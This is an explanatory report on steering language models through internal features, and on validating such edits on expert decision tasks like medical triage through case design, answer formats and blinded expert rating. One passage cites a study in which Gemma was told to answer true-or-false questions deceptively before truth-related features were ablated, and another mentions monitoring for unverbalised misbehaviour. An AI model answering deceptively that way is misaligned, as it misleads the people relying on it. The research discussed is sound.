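# Validating the steering of AI models through internal features on expert decision tasks

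## Steering a language model through its internal features

Steering changes what a language model writes by editing the intermediate results of its calculation while it runs. It leaves unchanged the user's text and the model's weights, the billions of fixed numbers that training produced. Researchers make the edit at a point where a concept such as "medical emergency" or "risk aversion" appears to leave a recognisable trace. They do this partly to test whether they have understood the trace, and partly in the hope of correcting models that make bad decisions. Bad decisions in medicine, hiring and finance can harm people, so anyone who proposes to steer a model in these fields needs evidence that the edit changes decisions as intended.

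### What there is to edit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on medical triage. That model has 28 layers, and each activation holds 3,584 numbers.

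A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's activation after layer $\ell$. The attention part (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activation for "shaky" in a patient's message can carry information about the lithium mentioned in the sentence before. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led survey, describes it as the shared channel through which the parts of a model exchange information. This design makes steering technically easy, because whatever an experimenter adds to the sum at layer 14 reaches layers 15 to 28 just as if the earlier layers had put it there.

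### Finding a concept in the numbers

Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed mixtures of all 3,584 numbers. A direction need not line up with any one number, just as north-east on a map lies along neither axis. If "medical emergency" has a direction, activations on alarming messages lie further along it than activations on dull ones. An activation's distance along a direction is called its component. The assumption that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite a fair number of representations that it fits badly.

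The simplest way to get a direction is to compare the model's activations on two sets of texts, such as a hundred messages from patients in danger and a hundred routine ones. The experimenter runs the model on both sets, averages each set's activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result includes everything that differs between the sets, so if patients in danger also write shorter messages, the "emergency" direction will partly be a direction for short messages.

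Training a probe also produces a direction. A probe is a simple classifier, typically logistic regression, that is trained to predict from an activation alone whether the text has some property. It learns one weight for each number in the activation, and those weights form the direction. A probe that scores well shows that the information is present in the activation, but finding out whether later layers use it requires editing the activation.

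Subtraction and probing both require somebody to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns, from a large stock of the model's activations, to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of very many:

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_F d_F$$

The $d$'s are fixed directions, $b$ is a constant offset, and each $f$, which is zero or positive, measures how much of its direction the activation contains. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the sum of the $f$'s, and the second penalty drives nearly all the $f$'s to zero. Each unit, with its direction, is a feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with about 34 million features at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token,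 and about 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Features come without names, so people or another language model label each one after reading the texts on which it has its highest values. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one doctor might label "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Their paper for physicians, *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, recommends SAEs for auditing a model after the fact, but warns that the features cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

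A feature's label can mislead about what the feature does, even when everyone accepts the label. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model what colour grass is. Using a method closely related to the SAE, they found two features that both responded to green things. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to be related to colour codes in programming. When they asked for the hex code for green, suppressing it made the model give the code for blue.

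A concept bottleneck model doesn't need the search, because its developers choose the concepts beforehand and train the model to route its computation through them. Each concept then has a named slot. Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, has 33,732 medical concepts. Each gets a value between 0 and 1 whenever the model runs, and an operator can overwrite any of these values. Overwriting a value may still have little effect on the output. Basu and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Shin and colleagues, in which such changes could fail to reach the output because the model had learned to send information around the bottleneck.

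### Four edits, and two alternatives to editing

Suppose an activation's component along the emergency direction is typically 4 for routine messages and 10 for true emergencies. Adding the direction with a steering strength of 5 raises these values to 9 and 15. Ablation sets the component to zero for every message, which is far below both typical values, so the later layers receive an activation unlike those they normally process. The affine edit sets the component to a neutral value that the experimenter chooses from data, perhaps 7, halfway between the two groups. The activation then stays within the usual range but no longer separates emergencies from routine messages along that direction.

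Clamping is the usual edit for the features of an SAE and for the slots of a concept bottleneck. The experimenter fixes a feature at a chosen value whatever the text is, and the SAE turns the altered set of values back into an activation. A message on which the feature already had that value keeps it. (Experimenters also ablate single features, which amounts to clamping them at zero.)

Prompting and fine-tuning can also make a triage model more cautious. Prompting changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction to treat unexplained symptoms as urgent. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. Steering needs no further training, and an operator can switch it on for one message and off for the next. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet will usually lack. Because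 a written instruction is so easy to add, steering is worth the trouble only if it works better than prompting.

### One message, with and without an edit

A clinic uses a model to sort incoming messages into "urgent" and "routine". This one is invented:

> Hi, can I get more of the ibuprofen for my back? I'm still on lithium, same dose as always. Been a bit shaky since yesterday and threw up twice.

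A pharmacist would pause before filling this seemingly ordinary refill request, because ibuprofen can raise blood lithium levels, and tremor and vomiting are signs of lithium poisoning.

Without an edit, the model splits the message into a few dozen tokens and passes their activations through the layers. At layer 14, the last token's activation has a component of 5 along the emergency direction, close to those of routine messages. After the remaining layers add their updates, the model gives the token "routine" the highest probability, and the message goes to the refill queue.

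The steered run is identical to the unsteered run up to layer 14, where the software adds 5 units of the direction to the last token's activation, raising its component along that direction to 10. (Some experimenters edit every token's activation.) Layers 15 to 28 then process the altered activation, and "urgent" now ranks first. A change in the model's decision between the unsteered and steered runs is called a decision flip, and in this case the flip corrects the model's error.

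The same edit could have had other results. The model might open its reply with concern for the patient, mention emergency services twice, and still put the message in the refill queue. Or it might mark this message "urgent" along with the next forty, including a request for hand cream. In that case, someone who read only the steered reply about the lithium would be pleased with the edit and not know how it affected the clinic's workload.

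### Expert decision tasks

Sorting the lithium message is an expert decision task. In such a task, the model gets the facts a professional would have about a case and must choose from a limited set of actions. Professionals' answers serve as the reference standard, and some errors are more serious than others. A missed poisoning can kill, while a false alarm may lead to no more than a phone call. Basu and colleagues built a task of this kind from 400 patient messages and vignettes, 144 of which contained a hazard. Three board-certified physicians independently judged whether each case was hazardous, how severe it was and what should happen next, then settled disagreements by consensus. Medical exam questions meet most of the definition, but every wrong answer usually loses the same one point.

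Hiring and finance also fit this form, but the standard for a correct decision is harder to apply. Two competent recruiters can disagree about whom to interview, and the right investment depends on how much risk the investor wants to bear.

A changed decision on an expert decision task is better evidence that steering works than a changed tone or topic, partly because of how directions are made. A direction made from emergency messages contains a lot of emergency vocabulary, so adding it to the residual stream can raise the probability of words like "ambulance" fairly directly, without affecting the computation that separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. There is also no wrong answer for tone, so any shift towards alarm counts as success if alarm was the aim. A decision, however, has to change in some cases and stay the same in others, and the reference standard determines which.

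It is not always easy to tell a change in a model's decision from a change in its tone. In the triage trial the models answered in free text, and Basu and colleagues counted an answer as a detected hazard if it contained words from lists of emergency and urgent terms, so an edit that only made the vocabulary more alarming could count as a corrected decision. A changed decision on its own also proves little, since an arbitrary disturbance will change the answer in some borderline cases. Sometimes the aim is to change the tone, for example to make a reply to a frightened patient kinder.

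### How steering developed

By 2016, researchers could steer image generators by shifting their activations along a direction that corresponded to smiling. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced an important early method for language models, activation addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's, and added the difference while the model continued unrelated text. In GPT-2-XL, a small model even then, a direction for weddings added at the layer where it worked best brought wedding words into more than 90% of continuations, against about 2% without it. On another model, OPT, steering lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the text somewhat less fluent. Turner and colleagues measured success by topic, sentiment and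 toxicity, and did not test steering on decision tasks.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers more truthful. They used probes to find the attention heads, small subunits of the model's attention layers, whose outputs differed most between true and false statements. As the model answered questions, they shifted the outputs of only those heads along a "truthful" direction by a set number of standard deviations. This came closer to testing a decision, because benchmark questions have right answers, but the questions don't resemble the cases that professionals handle.

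In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to the middle layer of a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for programming errors at a high value made the model report an error in correct code, and clamping it far below zero made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. These were single demonstrations, with no count of how often the edits worked over a large set of cases.

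### Steering research in 2026

The largest research groups have since turned away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move towards problems whose solutions they could test, in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues). Anthropic's team describes a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which emphasises catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less.

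Simple tools have done rather well. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that subtracting the activations on a single pair of prompts was what worked in one of the team's case studies. The value of SAEs as steering tools is still disputed. The benchmark paper AxBench found that even simple baselines beat them, but *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a page by an adviser of the AxBench researchers, records a reply whose title asserts that SAEs can outperform those baselines.

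Critics and practitioners agree that reliability is steering's main weakness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) concludes that steering with SAE features is not yet reliable enough to debug a model, because the same edit can work on one input and fail or do damage on another. Barez and colleagues add that a direction found on one task or model may not work on another. They accept successful steering as evidence that the edited direction influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of how the model produces that behaviour, since one edit can disturb several features at once.

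The triage trial by Basu and colleagues shows why people keep trying to steer models through their internal features. A probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, while the model's own answers missed more than half of the hazards.

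## Choosing the claim to test and building the decision task

The claim that we can make Qwen act on hazards is separate from, and stronger than, the claim that we can read those hazards from its activations. Anyone planning or reading about a steering trial should first settle which claim is being tested, because that determines what the trial has to measure.

### Five claims of rising strength

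| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature tracks the concept | On new cases, the feature is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent, even where the vocabulary misleads |
| Editing the feature changes outputs | Steered and unsteered runs on the same cases differ by more than a random edit of the same size would produce |
| The edit changes decisions in the intended direction | A count of decision flips each way, including on cases where the decision should stay the same |
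| Decisions become better by an expert standard | A count of errors corrected and errors newly caused, scored against experts' answers |
| The gain holds in real use | A comparison, preferably randomised, among the people who use the system and on the cases they normally get |

Each claim in the table can be true while the one below it is false.

Even the weakest claim is easy to get wrong, because a probe can score well after learning the wrong thing. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a robotics paper, describes a probe that should locate whichever object the robot is reaching for. If a red mug was the only target in the training data, the probe may have learned only to locate the red mug. A chest-pain feature has the same fault if it activates just as strongly when a patient writes "no chest pain".

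A feature that tracks its concept may still have no useful effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models on how well they matched the words that activated them and how strongly they promoted matching words in the output. Few features scored high on both. One feature responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it did nothing useful, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". In the triage trial, Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Clamping the top 20 neither corrected a missed hazard nor disrupted a correct detection.

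*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between association and intervention. It adds that even an intervention supports a claim only about the conditions tested.

Steering can change a model's output without changing its decisions as intended. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering raised the average score of the target answer relative to its alternative, yet 29% to 43% of individual samples moved the opposite way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem mainly to training examples whose activation differences point in inconsistent directions. An average hides these reversals, as well as cases where the scores move but the top option stays the same, so a trial of decisions has to count changes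 in the chosen option case by case.

An edit can flip answers in a consistent direction without improving accuracy. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ablated SAE features associated with truth. Ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. This is good evidence that the shared features influence the model's answers. But in a set of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "true" to "false" and only 4 went the other way, and accuracy did not rise from the 40% measured before the edit. The edit made the model say "false" more often, whether or not "false" was correct.

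Medical exam questions show the same gap on a larger scale. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) reran three steering conditions on 1,273 questions, and 38% to 56% of answers changed. In the wider set of experiments, no fixed direction reliably improved accuracy, and some made it clearly worse.

Finally, better decisions on a test set may bring no benefit in a clinic. A nurse might already catch most of the messages that the unsteered model misses, or might start ignoring a steered model that raises too many alarms. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported findings do not automatically support a conclusion that combines them, because the system, the cases or the outcome may change between them. Reynolds cites legal-research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations based on their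 design. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Even a randomised trial in one clinic supports only a limited claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting that assignment to AI assistance caused an average change of a given size, and warns against extending that result to other populations, organisations or versions of the system without more evidence.

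The stronger claims don't guarantee the weaker ones either. An edit to a mislabelled feature can improve decisions, and a hospital might reasonably use it. But the explanation for the improvement would be wrong, and nobody could predict when the improvement would stop.

### What the edit is for

Whether a flip counts as a success depends on the purpose of the edit. If the purpose is to correct errors, the experimenter needs a reference standard and two rates. The correction rate is the share of originally wrong decisions that steering makes right, and the disruption rate is the share of originally right decisions that it makes wrong. Neither rate means much alone. For example, steering a model to mark every message "urgent" would correct every missed hazard, but it would also make every correct non-urgent decision wrong.

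To test whether steering removes the influence of an attribute, such as an applicant's race, the experimenter needs pairs of cases that differ only in that attribute. The experimenter then measures how often the two decisions in a pair differ, and any gap in average outcomes between the groups. Neither measurement requires agreement on whom to hire. But a model that rejects everybody would show no differences, so the experimenter must also check that the decisions remain sensible. In medicine, some attributes should influence the decision. For example, a patient's pregnancy should affect which drugs the model recommends.

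The third possible purpose is to shift a preference, for instance to make a model more cautious. Here the target is a particular trade-off between errors. Suppose a missed emergency is $R$ times as bad as a false alarm, and the model puts the probability of an emergency at $p$. Sending the patient to hospital has an expected cost of $1-p$, and not sending them has an expected cost of $pR$. Sending them is therefore the better choice when

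$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

The threshold is 20% when $R = 4$ and 5% when $R = 19$. An experimenter can request a ratio, observe which cases the model escalates, and calculate the ratio its decisions imply.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for emergency triage, using 1,248 case variants and each model's own probability estimates. The researchers stated the ratio in the prompt and edited no features, but the measure would work equally well for a feature edit. All the Claude models moved in the requested direction, but generally by less than requested. The models' default ratios varied considerably and were hard for clinicians to predict, so a trial should measure the default ratio too.

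The same result can count as a success for one purpose and a failure for another. Tiwari and colleagues' edit would fairly consistently make a model reluctant to answer "true", but it is useless for correcting mistakes. Similarly, an edit that lowers a triage model's threshold will make the model catch more hazards and raise more false alarms, but it will not make the model better at telling hazardous cases from safe ones.

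### Written cases and real records

Once the claim and purpose are clear, the experimenter needs cases. Exam questions are easy to get and come with answer keys, but some of the questions are flawed. Vignettes that experts write for the experiment and records of real cases are more realistic.

Basu and colleagues used 200 physician-written vignettes and 200 real patient messages. The vignettes included 132 hazards in 18 categories, among them anaphylaxis, drug interactions and suicide risk. The real messages came from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and contained only 12 hazards, too few to measure detection precisely. Unsteered Qwen caught 3 of the 12, and the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 7% to 59%. Even if an edit doubled the number caught, the improvement could be hard to distinguish from chance.

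Vignettes supply enough dangerous cases, but their writers have already picked out and made precise some of the details that a model would have to identify in a real patient's account. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 vignettes from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant. The vignettes are written in the first person, yet they contain exact symptom durations, numbered inhaler doses and, in half the cases, vital signs or laboratory values. Real patients describe sensations vaguely, mix up symptoms and worry about irrelevant things.

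Rewriting vignettes to sound more natural can accidentally change their medical meaning. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite the 60 cases in patients' language without adding or removing facts. A physician found that eight rewrites had changed the urgency or the content, and the team replaced them.

The amount of context also affects accuracy. When six leading models gave free-text answers to the rewritten cases, they were right on 84.7% of cases that included objective measurements and 72.6% of those with symptoms alone. Leaving out information can also make a case less realistic. Someone with long-standing type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading to hand, so a vignette without one describes an unusual patient. Context also matters in hiring, where a description of the employer can change how a model treats otherwise identical applicants.

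### The share of dangerous cases

Hazards appeared in 66% of Basu and colleagues' vignettes and 6% of their real messages. That difference alone can make a useful alarm look like a nuisance, or make a nuisance alarm look useful.

Take a model that catches 80% of hazards (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of harmless cases alone (its specificity). Among 1,000 cases with the vignettes' share of hazards, it raises 528 correct alarms on the 660 hazards and 34 false alarms on the 340 harmless cases. About 94% of its alarms are right. Among 1,000 cases with the real messages' share, it raises 48 correct alarms on 60 hazards and 94 false alarms on 940 harmless cases. Now only about 34% are right, although the model is no worse at its job. With $\pi$ for the share of hazards, the general formula is

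$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\pi)}$$

The effect on a steering trial is just as large. Suppose an edit raises this model's sensitivity to 90% and lowers its specificity to 85%. Per 1,000 vignettes, it catches 66 more hazards and adds 17 false alarms, but per 1,000 real messages, it catches only 6 more hazards and adds 47 false alarms. A clinic that considers a missed hazard twenty times as bad as a false alarm would still accept the edit, but one that considers it five times as bad would reject it.

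Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between vignettes and real messages, so recalculating with the real share of hazards is only a first correction. Unsteered Qwen detected 47% of the hazards in the vignettes but 25% of those in the real messages, while its specificity was 68% on the vignettes and 90% on the real messages. On the vignettes, 62 of its 84 alarms were correct, compared with 3 of 21 on the real messages. Vignettes can still help supply enough hazards, provided the experimenter reports results for the two sets separately.

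### Turning an answer into a decision

A fixed set of options makes scoring easy because software can read the chosen letter, but it can change the model's answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested each model on one asthma emergency 25 times with four lettered options and 25 times with free-text answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department from the lettered options but recommended it every time in free text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was correct 4 times with the lettered options and 25 times in free text. Two Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

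Free text is not always better either. On the 60 rewritten cases, the six models averaged 78.7% when they answered in prose and 84.4% when they had to give a single letter. Part of the difference may come from scoring. Two of the six models each converted every prose answer to one of the four urgency levels, and they disagreed on 11.5% of the answers.

The conversion mattered most in the four clearest emergencies. The scorers placed half of the prose answers one level below emergency, at "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers were more urgent than that label suggests, because they told the patient to be seen today and to go to the emergency department if a test was abnormal or they couldn't do it. With forced letters, 21% of answers fell below the emergency level. Each format produced new answers, so the researchers could not fully separate a change in the advice from a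 change in how it was scored.

About 60% of all prose answers made escalation depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question. A single-message test treats this first reply as the final decision. A steering edit that only made the model more definite, so that it wrote "go now" instead of "go if your glucose is high", would therefore raise the score on emergencies without improving the model's judgement of who is in danger.

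Searching the prose for keywords, as in the triage trial, is even cruder, because an answer can mention the right action without it being the final choice. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a test of cancer care decisions, the reasoning text named the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. The final decision should therefore be scored separately from the reasoning. Where the budget allows, running the same cases with fixed options and with free text shows whether a steering result depends on the format.

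### The same cases with two answer formats

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked inside three smaller open models to see where the answer format takes effect (*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*). They used the same 60 cases and four urgency levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Half the cases had two acceptable answers. In the main comparison, the clinical text was identical in both formats, and the multiple-choice version added 50 to 60 tokens of instructions and options at the end.

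The researchers also trained probes to tell whether a case might need emergency care. The table gives each probe's AUC on the multiple-choice format. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random emergency case above a random other case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with multiple choice | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy with free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
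| Change with free text, in points | +16.7 | −10.0 | −6.7 |
| Urgency probe on the case text | 0.954 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Urgency probe where the model picks a letter | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.525 |

The changes in the two Gemma models are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031 for each), but the change in Qwen could easily be (p = 0.45).

Much of the smaller Gemma's difficulty came from how letters were assigned to the answer options. In the 14 cases it got right only in free text, it had chosen the option "within weeks" when the correct answer was "within 24–48 hours". Across the 23 other ways of assigning the letters, its accuracy averaged 69.8%, up from 55.0% and close to the free-text figure. Its choice tended to follow an option's content when the letter changed, so a preference for the letter B alone does not explain the errors. Reassigning the letters made little difference for the other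 two models.

In each model, the team tracked three SAE features that respond to medical text. In both formats, these features nearly always peaked on the patient's description. At the last token of the multiple-choice prompt, where the model picks its letter, all three were zero in all 60 cases. In the Gemma models, the features active at that token mostly responded to the added instructions and options.

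Some of the similarity between formats was inevitable, because these models process text from left to right, so options at the end of a prompt cannot affect the activations on the text before them. It is more informative that the medical features were inactive at the last token. Some medical information remained there in both Gemma models, since the urgency probe still worked fairly well, but in Qwen the probe fell to chance at the one layer tested. The probe weakened by a similar amount at the end of the free-text prompts, so the multiple-choice format is not the only cause.

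### Where to apply the edit

These findings rule out intervening on a medical feature at the token where the model picks its letter. Ablating the feature there would do nothing, because it is already at zero. Clamping it to a high value would change the activation, but it would give the later layers a signal that they did not receive at that position in any of the 60 cases. A feature for medical content in general is also a poor candidate for changing urgency.

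If a feature is active on the case text, it makes more sense to edit it there, but the effect then has to reach the answer through attention in later layers. The layer examined in the smaller Gemma was 29 of 34, which leaves only five layers to carry the effect. An edit at an earlier layer would leave more, provided the feature exists there.

The layout of a model's internal activity is not enough to predict where an edit will work. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues tried two edits in the smaller Gemma. One ablated the features that best distinguished the formats, and the other changed activations along the direction that best distinguished them. Across 60 cases, these edits changed between zero and two answers, and the changed answers stayed within the acceptable range. But the edits were small. The ablation removed about 0.4% of an activation's size on average, and the strongest edit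 along the direction came to under 7%. A larger edit, or one at another layer, might change more answers.

A trial should therefore fix the answer format first, record where the chosen feature is active in that format, and test edits to the feature over the case text and at the final token as separate conditions. It should also vary the order of the options. Otherwise, an edit to a model like the smaller Gemma could appear to improve its medical judgement when it had only compensated for a badly matched answer key.

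## What domain experts are asked to judge

When researchers report that experts validated a steering method, the experts may have labelled the test cases, named the features, rated the model's answers, or used a steering tool themselves. Each task provides different evidence. For example, doctors can label every case and name every feature in a trial without reading any answers from the steered model.

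### Labelling cases

Experts who label cases decide the right answer before anyone steers the model, as the three physicians did in Basu and colleagues' triage trial. The experimenter can then reuse this reference standard to score any number of edits and steering strengths. Because the experts never see the model's answers, persuasive writing can't sway them.

But labels cover only the decision the experimenter asked about. Suppose a steered model marks the lithium message "urgent" and also advises the patient to keep taking ibuprofen until a nurse calls. The answer gets a full score, although the advice could worsen the poisoning.

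Existing labels need checking too. OpenAI's o1 model apparently got 63 of 1,273 medical exam questions wrong. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) traced each of the 63 to the question bank it came from. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them, and the publishers had since corrected ambiguities in another twelve. If an edit made a model agree with the old answer key on those questions, the trial would count the changes as corrections even though they weren't improvements.

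### Naming features

In the study by Liu and colleagues, two of the researchers, one a physician, named 15 features of a small reasoning model. Working separately, they read the texts that activated each feature most strongly and looked at which words the feature made more likely. They then agreed on descriptions through discussion and sorted the features into five groups, including following clinical protocols and picking out the decisive clues.

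These groups resembled the types of reasoning error the researchers had found in larger models. However, the same two people had worked out the error types, so the resemblance is not independent evidence. Liu and colleagues also caution that the resemblance does not show that steering a group of features corrects the matching errors.

A feature's name is more convincing if another expert, given only the name and a batch of new texts, can predict which texts will activate the feature. Success would show that the name describes when the feature is active, but not what happens when someone edits the feature, as Goel and colleagues' two "green" features illustrate.

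### Rating steered and unsteered answers

Experts who rate answers judge the effect of the edit directly, and they can spot harmful advice that nobody thought to label in advance. Their ratings apply only to the answers they read, so a change of feature or strength calls for new ratings. A sound procedure looks like this:

1. Choose the cases at random before anyone reads the answers, and include cases where the decision should stay the same.
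2. Run the model on each case with and without the edit, keeping the prompt and all other settings the same.
3. Give the answers neutral labels and put them in random order. Someone who does no rating keeps the key. Don't tell the raters which answers are steered or what the edit is for.
4. Write a rubric that defines an acceptable decision and a harmful one, and try it out on cases that are not in the trial.
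5. Ask for separate scores for the decision and for the reasons behind it.
6. Have at least two experts score every answer independently.
7. Fix a rule for disagreements in advance, for instance that a third expert decides, and keep the original scores.

The separate scores matter because a model can be right by luck. It might correctly send the lithium patient to urgent care, but only because it wrongly takes the vomiting as a sign of food poisoning. The same model may well miss a patient who has the tremor but hasn't vomited.

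Blinding can fail even when nobody tells the raters which answers were steered, because strong steering can cause repeated words or odd phrasing. The experimenter should not fix these flaws, since they are a side effect that the raters ought to see. Instead, the experimenter should ask the raters at the end to guess which answers were steered. If they guess right much more than half the time, the paper should report that.

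When two experts disagree, a third expert's vote settles the answer, but the case remains just as unclear. Results are therefore worth reporting both with and without the contested answers. If steering appears to help only when those answers are included, the apparent benefit depends on who happened to cast the deciding votes.

Some published evaluations differ greatly from this procedure. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025), the rater was a language model. It was told which text was steered and in what direction, then scored how well the text matched that direction from 1 to 100. Giving a rater this information is likely to bias it toward finding the intended effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a blinded evaluation of 800 pairs of responses, but its rater was also a language model, which the word "blinded" can obscure.

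A limited literature search found no published trial in which professionals rated steered and unsteered answers from their own field without knowing which was which. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) knew of only two earlier studies that had measured the effects of steering on users. In one, 12 people tried an interface for exploring a model's features.

In the other, much larger study, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people recruited online. The participants read texts from a Llama 3 model steered towards six emotions at eight strengths, including zero, and rated the emotion and how easy the text was to understand. Moderate steering reliably strengthened most emotions and kept the text comprehensible, though it had little effect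 on surprise. The study is good evidence that readers notice steering, but it tested tone rather than decisions.

*Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) describes a smaller blind comparison of how distant a fictional character sounded. When the reader noticed a difference, the steered reply usually seemed more distant, as intended. Steering also sometimes made the character avoid answering the question, which a rating of tone alone would have missed.

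### How far two raters agree

Suppose two physicians each rate 100 answers as acceptable or not:

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 70 | 10 |
| First rater rejects | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 82 answers. That sounds good, but both physicians accept most answers, so they would often agree even if neither read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

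$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater accepts. The first rater accepts 80% of the answers and the second 78%. By chance, both would accept $0.80 \times 0.78 = 62.4\%$ and both would reject $0.20 \times 0.22 = 4.4\%$, so $p_e$ is 66.8%. Kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.668}{1 - 0.668} \approx 0.46$$

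The raters achieved a bit less than half of the agreement possible beyond chance. If each had accepted half of the answers, the same 82% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.64. Papers should therefore report the counts along with kappa. Calculating kappa separately for steered and unsteered answers also helps, because a drop under steering may mean that the edit made the model's advice harder to interpret. Kappa does not measure accuracy, since two physicians who share a mistaken belief about lithium would agree perfectly.

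Data from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, suggest how much disagreement to expect. Physicians judged whether a model's answer met a written criterion, usually two physicians per case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all judgements were positive, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is a little under 0.4.

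Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the specific combination of case, answer and criterion, or from individual physicians judging inconsistently. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual raters, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

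Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases without such uncertainty. Where medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed on only 13.4%. Supplying the missing facts can therefore reduce disagreement, but not by much, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It also makes a case less like a real patient's message. As a compromise, an experimenter can leave the case unchanged and let raters answer "depends on missing information", provided they name the information.

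The HealthBench data have two gaps that a steering trial could avoid. About 94% of cases had exactly two raters, so a split left no majority. And no physician rated the same case twice, so real differences of opinion can't be separated from individual physicians' inconsistency. Showing each rater a few of the same answers again some weeks later would add little work. The inconsistency could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

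### What a small sample can show

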